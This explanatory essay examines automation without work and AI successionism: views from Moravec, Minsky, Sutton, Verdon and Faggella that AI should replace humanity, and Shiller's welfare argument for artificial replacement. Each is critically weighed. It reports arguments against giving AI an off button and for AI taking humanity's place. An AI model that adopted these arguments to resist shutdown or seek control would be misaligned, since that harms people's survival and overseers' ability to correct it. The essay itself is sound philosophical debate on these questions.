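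The comparison also shows that outcomes can vary a great deal, since oil income evidently doesn't determine whether rulers provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

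Eibl and Hertog think rulers in countries like Oman built welfare states partly because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who gives way to a threat can later return to repression, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolts hopeless. Events in Marienthal are another reason to doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people without work. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members there between 1927 and 1931, and the jobless became less active in politics rather than more rebellious. They kept voting, though, and the party's share of the vote stayed at about 80%.

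Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest in the world. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, as Drago and Laine point out, and few countries are in that position now.

Democracies already support millions of people who don't work. Pensioners produce little that a treasury can tax, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, which shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But today's pensioners also have working relatives, and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves. In a fully automated economy, the owners of the machines would be paying for everyone else and would not expect to need the same help one day.

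According to a summary of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine's remedy includes developing technologies that keep humans relevant. Danaher recommends the opposite, but the disagreement is smaller than it seems, because he judges work by its effect on people's lives while Drago and Laine value it as leverage. Even a tedious job can give a worker the power to strike. If people had other, equally reliable leverage, Drago and Laine would have much less reason to keep them in work.

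### When it would be welcome

An end to the need for human work would be welcome only if people had a good income that those in power could not easily take away. A monthly payment that a government can cancel is a weak guarantee. Shares in the machines would be better if people couldn't lose them through debt or bad luck, but property rights also depend on courts and police. People would therefore need political power that didn't depend on their usefulness as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, and that might require limits on who can command automated forces.

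People would also need things to do together. Marienthal's workers had built a nursery school, which closed because they could no longer pay the teacher. A society without jobs would have to maintain its schools, clubs and theatres for their own sake, and teach children to use their freedom well. It should also let people do some things themselves even when a machine would do them better, particularly caring for each other and deciding how to be governed.

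If all this were in place, most people would probably be better off than they are now, especially those whose jobs are exhausting or degrading. Some would still lose something important. Danaher admits he would feel the loss of his own job, which is a large part of who he is, but says he is unusually privileged and that many people already find most of their purpose outside work.

While employers and governments still need human labour, workers can demand a share in the machines and strike if they don't get it. Once nobody needs their labour, they would have much less to bargain with. A person could therefore look forward to a world without work and still have good reason to resist losing their job before that share is guaranteed.

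## Who wants AI to take humanity's place, and why?

Danaher wants machines to take over human work, but he wants humans to enjoy the result. Successionists think it would be good for AI to take the place of humanity itself, or at least that nobody should try to prevent it.

People apply the label to those with quite different attitudes. Some want succession. Others think it will happen whatever anyone does, and may dread it. Still others would accept it only if the AI met certain conditions. Press reports often blur these attitudes. The headline of Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes hope, but the article says only that some of these figures are "pretty okay with" humanity being replaced or wiped out. Landymore was summarising a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics".

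### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential early case for succession in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he predicts that humanity's "own artificial progeny" will usurp it, but denies that this would mean oblivion. He argues that humans inherit genes and culture, and that culture still needs humans to keep it going, though machines do more of that work every year. Human DNA will be "out of a job", he writes, once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next.

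Moravec did not expect the machines to be cruel. Elon University quotes a 1995 interview in which he said that robots were much more likely to "resurrect us" than our biological children were. His later book, *Robot*, suggests ways for humans to live comfortably in a fully automated economy, according to his web page *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*. He seems to have welcomed machines surpassing humans while hoping that humans would still live pleasantly.

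Marvin Minsky, who founded MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He expected people to replace their worn-out organs, then connect electronics to their brains, and eventually replace the brains entirely. Since people would be turning themselves into machines, he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He thought we could design our mind-children to think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute might seem as long to them as a year does to us.

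Minsky moves between two futures that are very different for the people involved. A woman who replaces her brain bit by bit and remains herself throughout may lose nothing, but if she dies and a robot outlives her, she has lost everything, however well the robot does. The term "mind-children" hides this difference when it is used for both the robot and the rebuilt woman.

Minsky was blunter in conversation. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls objecting in 1993 that science done by machines wouldn't be human science. Minsky called him a racist and said humans were just "dressed up chimpanzees". Horgan saw no sign of irony, but a former associate of Minsky's had warned him not to use an outrageous remark unless Minsky confirmed it three times.

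Richard Sutton, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, argues against controlling AI by comparing it to a child. In extracts from Price's essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

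The comparison between AIs and children is weaker than it sounds. Parents can do without an off button partly because a toddler can't do much damage, and adults who turn violent face the police. Parents also know that their children can suffer, which nobody has established for AI. And even devoted parents would hardly accept their children killing them and everyone else. If AIs turn out to have moral status, the comparison gives people a reason to treat them kindly, but people can do that without giving them control of the world.

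### Speeding it up

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. Page may not have been eager for this to happen, and may only have thought it wrong to stop it.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, is eager for AI to take humanity's place. In 2022 he founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning it doesn't favour biological minds over artificial ones.

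Some of e/acc's admirers don't want AI to replace humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", but in a manifesto quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he says that people will always be the masters of technology. *My Cover Story in Jacobin* says he expects AI to bring a golden age of abundance. Sam Altman once told Verdon "you cannot outaccelerate me", but he was boasting about speed, which isn't evidence that he wants AI to replace humanity.

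### A successor that deserves it

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would want AI to take humanity's place only if it were a *worthy successor*, meaning an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly have it decide the future instead of humanity. On the page for the podcast interview *Richard Ngo*, he describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

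An AI would therefore have to be morally valuable as well as powerful. Faggella links moral value to the capacity for experience, which he calls the flame of consciousness. He told an audience in New York that humanity carries that flame now, but AI might spread it much further and have blissful experiences that people can't imagine. He also talks about "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively interprets as "the spark of life". Shapiro, who used to believe that humans were merely a stepping stone in the evolution of life, says Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

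Nobody knows how to check whether an AI meets Faggella's condition about consciousness. A language model that learned from human writing could describe bliss convincingly without experiencing any. If people handed over the world and then discovered their mistake, they probably couldn't take it back. Applied strictly, Faggella's conditions would rule out every AI that exists now, and perhaps every AI built before people understand consciousness much better.

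Kulveit opposes successionism but doesn't rule out ever handing over to AI. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity might choose a handover after careful thought. An admirable AI that seized power against nearly everyone's wishes could meet Faggella's conditions but not Kulveit's, which are about who decides.

Faggella organised a symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel, who covered it for Vox, could attend only if she named nobody except the keynote speakers. She reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool that helped humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only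 room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Over drinks afterwards, the guests said they wanted different things. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, although he expected only a select group to make it through the change. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would in a sense live on because the AIs had been trained on human text, but people don't survive death by leaving their writing behind.

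Because Carson and others at the symposium rejected succession, the list of companies represented there doesn't show how many of their employees want it.

### Resignation and merging

Some people who build AI expect humans to lose control but don't want that to happen. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI lab who thought that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, would end up ruling everyone. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no way to stop it and feared extinction more. After only three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. They expect people to lose their influence but survive, so they aren't hoping for AI to take humanity's place.

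Others hope to merge with AI. Sam Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He preferred a merger, which he thought could range from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a Truthdig article that quotes the post, argues that our biological species would still disappear if everyone became a digital mind.

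Musk used the same image on 5 October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The remark is odd because Page had accused Musk of favouring his own species. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took the post to mean that AI should replace humanity, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus found it terrifying. The post is too short to show whether Musk wants succession or was looking for something good about a future he expects anyway.

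The investor Peter Thiel is an even less certain case. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes how he hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to survive. He eventually said it should, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. His hesitation is weak evidence that he wants humans to die out.

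In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres objects that the term "successionism" leaves out many people in Silicon Valley. They reject the idea of AI replacing us but still want posthumans to take over from our biological species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of people.

Whether this would count as replacement depends partly on whether a transformed person is still the same person. A woman who swaps her neurons for electronic parts one at a time may well survive, but it is much less clear that she would if her brain died and a computer ran a copy of her mind. Minsky saw a limit to how much a person can change and stay the same person. He told Horgan that to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma feels when playing, he would have to become Yo-Yo Ma, and would then no longer be Minsky. A merger could also leave many people out. If only the biologist's select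 group made the transition, everyone else would have been replaced.

### If it will happen anyway

Kulveit lists inevitability among the ideas people use to build successionist views. He gives the example of Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that our only real choice is whether to hasten "this technological revolution" or wait for others to start it.

Even if succession were inevitable, it would not necessarily be good. A man with an incurable illness can be certain that it will kill him without being glad of it, and he will still care whether he dies next month or in 20 years. Delaying succession by a century would allow several more generations of people to live. The man Teslo met evidently believed that something was both unavoidable and undesirable.

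A successionist can reply that inevitability changes what people should do. Suppose a campaign for a better successor would raise the chance of getting a good one from 20% to 50%, while a campaign to prevent succession would achieve nothing. Then even people who want humans to last forever should join the first campaign. This is a good argument for taking Faggella's conditions seriously, but it depends on prevention being hopeless. If a campaign against succession had even a 10% chance of success, these people would have to weigh that chance against the better odds of a good successor. Someone who thought even the best AI would be a poor substitute for humanity might reasonably choose to campaign against succession.

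Succession may not be inevitable. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues. But OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, so some of the steps toward succession still depend on human decisions. Barnett and his co-authors write about a technological revolution, and powerful AI could be inevitable even if succession isn't. Believing that succession is inevitable may even help bring it about, as in Jedlička's example of the bank.

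Kulveit points out that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand where history is heading. This is a good reason to be wary of anyone who makes that claim, though it doesn't prove that successionists are wrong about the future.

### The next step in evolution

Successionists often call AI the next step in evolution. Shapiro thinks the physicist Max Tegmark expressed the idea best in his book *Life 3.0*. Life 1.0, such as a tree or an insect, does largely what its genes dictate. Life 2.0, which mostly means humans, can also learn and pass on knowledge. Life 3.0 would be machines that can redesign their own software and hardware. The numbers rank living things by how much they can change themselves, so a higher number doesn't mean a better form of life, although it sounds like one.

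Natural selection has no aims. It favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, which has led to larger brains in some species and the loss of working eyes in some cave fish. If a fungus wiped out humanity and spread across the planet, it would have succeeded by the same standard, and nobody would call that progress. Samuel Butler expected machines to overtake humans by a kind of evolution and concluded that people should destroy them.

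Verdon bases his version of the argument on physics. In notes on e/acc that Kulveit quotes, he argues that matter tends to reorganise itself to capture more usable energy and disperse it. He says this makes futures with more of that activity exponentially more likely, and one goal of e/acc is to speed up the process. But a likely future may be a terrible one. A forest fire also releases a lot of energy and disperses it quickly, and that is no reason to start one. If such futures are so much more likely, it is also unclear why anyone needs to help bring them about. If help is needed, people still need a reason to give it, and that reason can't come from physics.

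Moravec and Minsky had a better answer, which is that people can supply a purpose even if evolution has none. Moravec agreed that evolution is blind, but pointed out that it has produced beings who can look ahead and choose goals. He borrowed Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and suggested that humans could now guide the watchmaker's hand. Minsky likewise wrote about "unnatural selection", in which designers pursue explicit plans.

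This answers the objection, but it also means that the fact that evolution produced us is no longer a reason to choose succession over other futures. Moravec wanted intelligence to understand more and more, and someone who shares that goal might gladly make way for machines that understand the universe better than humans do. People could equally decide to make humans healthier and wiser, or to build machines that serve them.

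Faggella also replies that humans shouldn't want to stay as they are. He wrote on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be "a dumbass ending for earth life". He is right that preserving the present human body and brain forever would be a strange ambition, and few people wish that our ancestors had never changed. But humans can change without AI taking their place. Kulveit similarly accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as though they had shown that the form we are likely to get is good.

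### A comforting belief

Kulveit mainly tries to explain why successionism spreads. Most people working to make AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to see themselves as good. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad, and a possible catastrophe is hard to reconcile with a lifelong belief that technology makes the world better. Psychologists call such tension between beliefs cognitive dissonance, and Kulveit argues that ideas that relieve it tend to spread whether or not they are true. Successionism lets AI developers feel like heroes instead of people who are endangering everybody. Kulveit accepts that it is less common than other ways developers reassure themselves, such as telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is best for "the good guys" to build advanced AI first.

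Even if Kulveit is right about all this, successionism could still be true. A nervous passenger may believe that flying is safe because the thought calms her, and still be right. Kulveit says he set aside whether successionism is true to study how it spreads. He thinks it is false for separate reasons, including that most people want their children to inherit the future and that replacing humanity might destroy valuable things we don't yet understand.

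Explanations of this kind could also discredit almost any belief. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, commented that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that fear of AI catastrophe appeals to people partly because they enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret.

Kulveit replied that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding arguments for almost any position, so they tend to pick one that suits what they already believe. He also said close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, but gave no count. His reply justifies checking an argument more carefully when the person making it benefits from the conclusion, whether that person is an AI developer who finds succession noble or a safety researcher whose salary depends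 on other people's fear.

His explanation fits some successionists better than others. He expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as AGI approaches. But Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, and the field was in decline when Minsky called Horgan a racist in 1993. Neither man had much reason to feel guilty about building something dangerous. They seem to have admired intelligence and thought poorly of the human body and brain. People with those opinions may be more likely to go into AI, which could explain why successionists cluster there even if guilt isn't a cause.

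### How common is successionism?

No one seems to have a sound estimate of how many people want AI to take humanity's place. AI Impacts has asked researchers how likely human extinction is and how fast AI should progress, but their answers don't show whether they would welcome succession. A researcher who wants faster progress may want new medicines, and one who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may be horrified by it. People sometimes claim online that 5% to 10% of AI developers would find replacement acceptable. That figure is a guess without a survey to support it, and "acceptable" could mean anything from a massacre to a peaceful decline over thousands of years.

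Successionism is probably rare among the public. Samuel thinks the average person would find the symposium's ideas repugnant, and Faggella's remark to Carson implies he thinks most Americans disagree with him. Concern about human survival was widespread in Quinnipiac's September poll, which is consistent with this. But the poll doesn't measure how rare successionism is, since many of the people who weren't concerned presumably just thought the danger unlikely.

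Vox says that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential, while Shapiro calls its supporters a "growing, but still small, chorus". Both could be right, since a small group can have great influence. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs could shape decisions affecting everyone. She is troubled that prominent people can't even agree that humans should stay in control. The few who can build such AI are also hard to survey, and AI Impacts' latest sample probably includes too few of them.

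## Would happier artificial minds justify replacing humanity?

Happiness might be a better reason to welcome succession than evolution or inevitability, which are poor ones. Suppose people could build artificial minds much happier than humans, and each human used resources that could support several of them. Keeping humanity going would then mean less happiness in the world. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), concludes that in that case humanity should arrange its own extinction.

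### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out humanity's worst traits. Humans grow old, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, but a designer could aim for well-being instead.

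Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to think digital minds could have much greater well-being than humans. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Designers could try to build minds whose pleasures were as intense as our worst pains. Digital minds might also cost less to keep alive than humans, and run so fast that they experienced thousands of years of life in one calendar year.

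Shiller starts from the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Resources are limited, and the land and energy that sustain humans could sustain artificial minds with better lives. Shiller argues that once people can build such minds, they should let humanity die out and use the resources for its artificial successors.

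Shiller compares this to a principle of the philosopher Julian Savulescu, that parents who can choose between possible children should have the one they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, Shiller thinks parents should prefer it, and he considers it irrelevant that the child would be made of silicon. But Savulescu's principle is about a single couple's choice, whereas humanity would end if every couple had an artificial child.

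Shiller doesn't defend forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to commit suicide. Humanity might dwindle through low birth rates instead. If couples had one child on average, each generation would be half as large as the one before, and ten billion people would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to die out. Shiller thinks the last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" but leaves open whether people would be obliged to bring it about, and he doesn't claim that anyone should be barred from having children.

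These limits make extinction unlikely. If nobody is allowed to stop people from having children, a few communities that want to continue can keep humanity going indefinitely, whatever everyone else decides.

### The non-identity problem

The principle has to include the words "even if this changes who will exist" because of the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Any large policy affects when couples meet and conceive, so after a few generations the people alive will be different from those who would otherwise have existed. *Group prioritarianism* (Frank Hong, 2024) illustrates the problem using Parfit's example of a choice between exploiting and conserving the environment. The figures show levels of well-being.

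| Policy | People alive now | Future people if we exploit | Future people if we conserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 110 | 50 | Never exist |
| Conserve | 100 | Never exist | 100 |

Exploiting the environment seems wrong, but it is hard to say whom it harms. The future people with a well-being of 50 have lives worth living, and under the other policy they would never have been born.

Most people think it is wrong to improve our own lives if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more. Shiller makes this a second principle and argues that anyone who accepts it should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. Normally we can distinguish harming someone from failing to help them by asking how that person would otherwise have fared. We can't do this for people whose existence depends on our choice. A duty not to lower future well-being can then only be a duty not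 to choose a lower overall level over a higher one, which seems to require choosing the higher level.

Shiller adds that most important policies will have both good and bad effects in the far future. If only the bad effects counted, people would have to reject policies that did far more good than harm.

This is a good case for giving future benefits some weight, but it doesn't show that they matter as much as harms of the same size. Humanity also survives under both policies in Parfit's example. Someone can condemn exploiting the environment and still think that ending humanity would be a loss beyond any difference in well-being.

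### Objections that Shiller considers

Some people value human imperfection because a life without difficulty would leave nothing to achieve. Shiller agrees that overcoming obstacles can improve a life, but thinks it extremely unlikely that humans happen to have the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that the children will appreciate being solvent later. If some hardship is good, designers could include it in artificial minds, even by creating minds that have gambling problems or keep failing to find love.

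People could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting from scratch, because human bodies aren't easy to repair and our genes interact with our surroundings in complex ways. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

Others might want to preserve humans, as they do gorillas and blue whales, because the world would be less varied without them. Shiller replies that artificial minds could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that humans have done enormous damage to natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. But he concedes that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, which he considers consistent with the spirit of his proposal.

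Shiller expects some readers to find his conclusion so unacceptable that they decide one of his premises must be false, and he suggests which ones they might dispute. They could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know they had been created. He finds this reasonable but precarious, because a better understanding of minds might remove the doubt and leave the moral question unanswered. They could also claim that humans have some irreplaceable value, such as being natural, but Shiller thinks it would be arbitrary to treat naturalness as a chief virtue. Or they could say that we owe future generations very little, which few philosophers believe.

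His concession about small communities suggests that a person could accept all his premises and create the artificial minds without letting humanity disappear.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Ten billion humans each have a welfare of 60, on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it and 100 is the best life possible. Their total welfare is 600 billion. An artificial mind needs a tenth of the resources a human does, so the same resources could support 100 billion artificial minds. If they are conscious, each has a welfare of 95 and their total is 9,500 billion. If they aren't conscious, they have no welfare and the total is zero.

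On the *total view*, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Replacement has a higher expected total if the chance that the artificial minds are conscious is above 600/9,500, or about 6%, so a planner who held this view would replace humanity even if she were 93% sure that they felt nothing.

Other ways of judging outcomes, such as comparing average welfare, give different thresholds. So does prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Hong mentions a common version that adds up the square roots of each individual's welfare.

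| View | Score for humans | Score for artificial minds, if conscious | Replacement wins if the chance of consciousness is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 600 billion | 9,500 billion | 6% |
| Prioritarian (square roots) | 77 billion | 975 billion | 8% |
| Average | 60 | 95 | 63% |
| Person-affecting | – | No gain to count | Replacement never wins |

The total view and the average view differ so much because most of the gain in total welfare comes from the larger population. If medicine raised every human's welfare to 95, the artificial minds would still have ten times the total welfare because there would be ten times as many of them.

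The *person-affecting view* holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Artificial minds won't exist unless people build them, so on this view their happiness, even if certain, is no reason to build them. Hong finds that, of the standard theories he examines, only strong versions of this view avoid ranking a world of happier artificial minds above one that includes humans. Weaker versions, which give existing people special consideration but let other things count too, can still favour replacement.

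The strict view is hard to accept because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, it implies that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. It is also a poor defence of humanity in the long run. The existence of humans born 300 years from now, like that of artificial minds, depends on our choices, so the view gives us no reason to bring them into existence either.

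But the total view has uncomfortable consequences too. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. For instance, ten trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each would have a total welfare of 10,000 billion, more than the total for the 100 billion very happy minds in the example. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that a larger total alone justifies replacing humanity.

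Dan Hendrycks's *Eigenism* (2026) treats utilitarianism and selfishness as extremes of one formula, which multiplies each being's well-being by its connectedness to whoever is judging and adds up the results. A utilitarian gives everyone a connectedness of 1, and should therefore be willing to be replaced by anything that produces slightly more well-being. In the paper's example, someone who gave humans full weight would still favor replacement unless they gave artificial minds less than about 6% as much, so a moderate preference for humans wouldn't be enough to rule it out.

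### Leaving room for humans

Now suppose humans keep 1% of the resources. That would support 100 million people at the same standard of living as before, with a total welfare of 6 billion. The rest would support 99 billion artificial minds with a total welfare of 9,405 billion. The combined total of 9,411 billion is less than 1% below the total for complete replacement, so nearly all of the benefit comes from creating the artificial minds rather than from ending humanity.

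Someone who cared only about the expected total would still want the last 1% if the chance of consciousness was above 6%. But she would be risking a world without anyone in it for a very small gain. If the artificial minds turned out not to be conscious, surviving humans might discover the mistake and take back the resources, but nobody could do that if humans had died out.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a similar compromise in which humans keep only 0.01% of resources. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the artificial minds everything. Most humans might be nearly as content with it as with keeping everything, because artificial minds could make the world so much richer. If resources grew 10,000-fold, 0.01% would equal everything humanity has now.

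Hong looks for a theory on which replacing humanity completely would be worse than sharing resources with artificial minds. His group prioritarianism gives extra weight to worse-off groups, not just worse-off individuals. The value of an outcome is *g*(total human welfare) + *g*(total artificial welfare), where *g* rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. If *g* is the square root and artificial minds get 1,000 times as much well-being from the same resources, the best share for humans is about 0.1%. In the invented example, where artificial minds get only about 16 times as much, it is about 6%.

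If *g* is a logarithm, humans should get half in both cases. Hong's theory therefore protects humanity, but it doesn't determine how much humans should keep until someone justifies a particular *g*. Hong chose the square root for its simplicity. He also holds that adding a new group can't make the world better, so his theory gives people no reason to create the artificial minds.

Making a compromise last may be harder than agreeing on one. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be able to copy themselves quickly, which would let them outvote humans in a democracy or exhaust the budget for a universal basic income. They consider creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, but ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences to secure their consent. Many people would object if parents altered their children's genes to make them obedient.

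### Would anyone be there to be happy?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels but with no conscious beings to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children.

Shiller offers only a short argument that artificial minds would be conscious. Neurons seem to control everything we do, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, so engineers can probably build creatures that act like us. He admits it is debatable whether such creatures would experience anything, but thinks there would be considerable pressure to believe that they do.

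In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete humans will be at least as conscious as they are, but fears that only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness. He points out that consciousness in humans seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. This is weak evidence, since conscious minds without biological brains might not need brain waves.

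Most people think AI isn't conscious yet but may become so. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher put the chance that an AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

If the planner in the example adopted the researchers' 25% estimate, she would replace humanity on the total view and keep it on the average view. But the researchers were estimating the chance that at least one AI system would have experiences, and the chance that a particular 100 billion systems would have them could be much lower. The researchers also disagreed widely, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness.

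Researchers and members of the public both gave a median estimate of only 60% for the chance that people could tell if an AI had subjective experience. The median researcher would need to be 65% confident before giving an AI any moral consideration, and the median member of the public 67%. On the total view, 7% confidence is enough to justify ending humanity for the sake of artificial minds. People who need to be about two-thirds sure before considering an AI's interests would presumably need to be much surer before accepting human extinction for its sake.

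People could dismiss AIs that matter or value ones that don't. Introducing an interview with the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Qureshi and Wiblin warn that misjudging which AIs matter could be among the largest moral errors in history, because there may be so many of them. Ignoring the suffering of billions of conscious minds would be terrible, but people could stop mistreating AIs once they realised their mistake, whereas nobody could bring back humanity after it had been replaced.

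Even if the minds were certainly conscious, they might not be happy. Suppose there were a 53% chance that each had a welfare of 95 and a 47% chance that each had −95, a life of misery. The expected total would be 570 billion, less than the 600 billion for humans. To justify replacement, people would need to know that the minds were conscious and also a good deal about how they felt.

### Would they care about anything worthwhile?

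In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts, and that losing just one could make the future almost worthless. One of his examples is a mind that never gets bored, which might find the best experience available and repeat it forever.

If welfare is simply pleasure, such a mind could easily score 95. Other theories of welfare have similar difficulties. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare means getting what one wants, people could design minds that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars. Satisfying these minds perfectly would take almost no resources, but few people would want humanity to be replaced by them. Some philosophers avoid this problem by excluding unreasonable preferences, but they then have to explain which preferences are reasonable.

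Shiller could reply that he means artificial minds that are wise, loving and good-humoured. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore an objection to Shiller's assumption that such minds will be easy to build. The unreliable model that OpenAI shelved in 2026 suggests that developers are still far from being able to choose an AI's character. But Yudkowsky may exaggerate how easily value is lost. A mind that never got bored but loved its friends and wanted to understand the universe might have a strange life that still had value.

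Alexander takes a position between these two. In his optimistic story, AIs with hopes and dreams settle the galaxy, argue about politics and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. By default, he expects something in between. He thinks almost any AI would have a use for physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains work, and a machine optimised for a single goal might have no music.

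In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano distinguishes between an AI that deserves sympathy and one that would be a good successor. He allows that an AI that doesn't share human values might still be a good successor, but he distrusts the comparison between AIs and children that makes some people optimistic. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate, and by that comparison the future might belong to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space maximising its profits.

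How the successors come to power matters too. Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, but he thinks people would still be right to defend themselves, because the aliens would be violating their rights to life, liberty and property. This is an objection to anyone who would accept a takeover by AIs as long as the AIs were happy, but not to Shiller's proposal, because he rules out force.

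### What would be bad about human extinction?

Shiller says others have convincingly argued that it isn't bad in itself for humanity to end sooner rather than later. He cites James Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002), which argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. Trisel's *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004) also finds this argument convincing.

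Lenman's argument gives Shiller limited support. Lenman thinks people can still have good personal and local reasons to care about humanity's survival. A woman can want her grandchildren to have grandchildren of their own without believing that the universe would be worse without those descendants. Lenman's conclusion also conflicts with the total view, on which every additional happy generation makes the world better. Someone who uses the total view to argue for replacement can't also rely on Lenman to dismiss the loss of future human lives.

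Shiller cites David Benatar on the shortcomings of human life, but as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life at all. That is an argument for extinction but not for replacement, since happy artificial minds would be conscious too.

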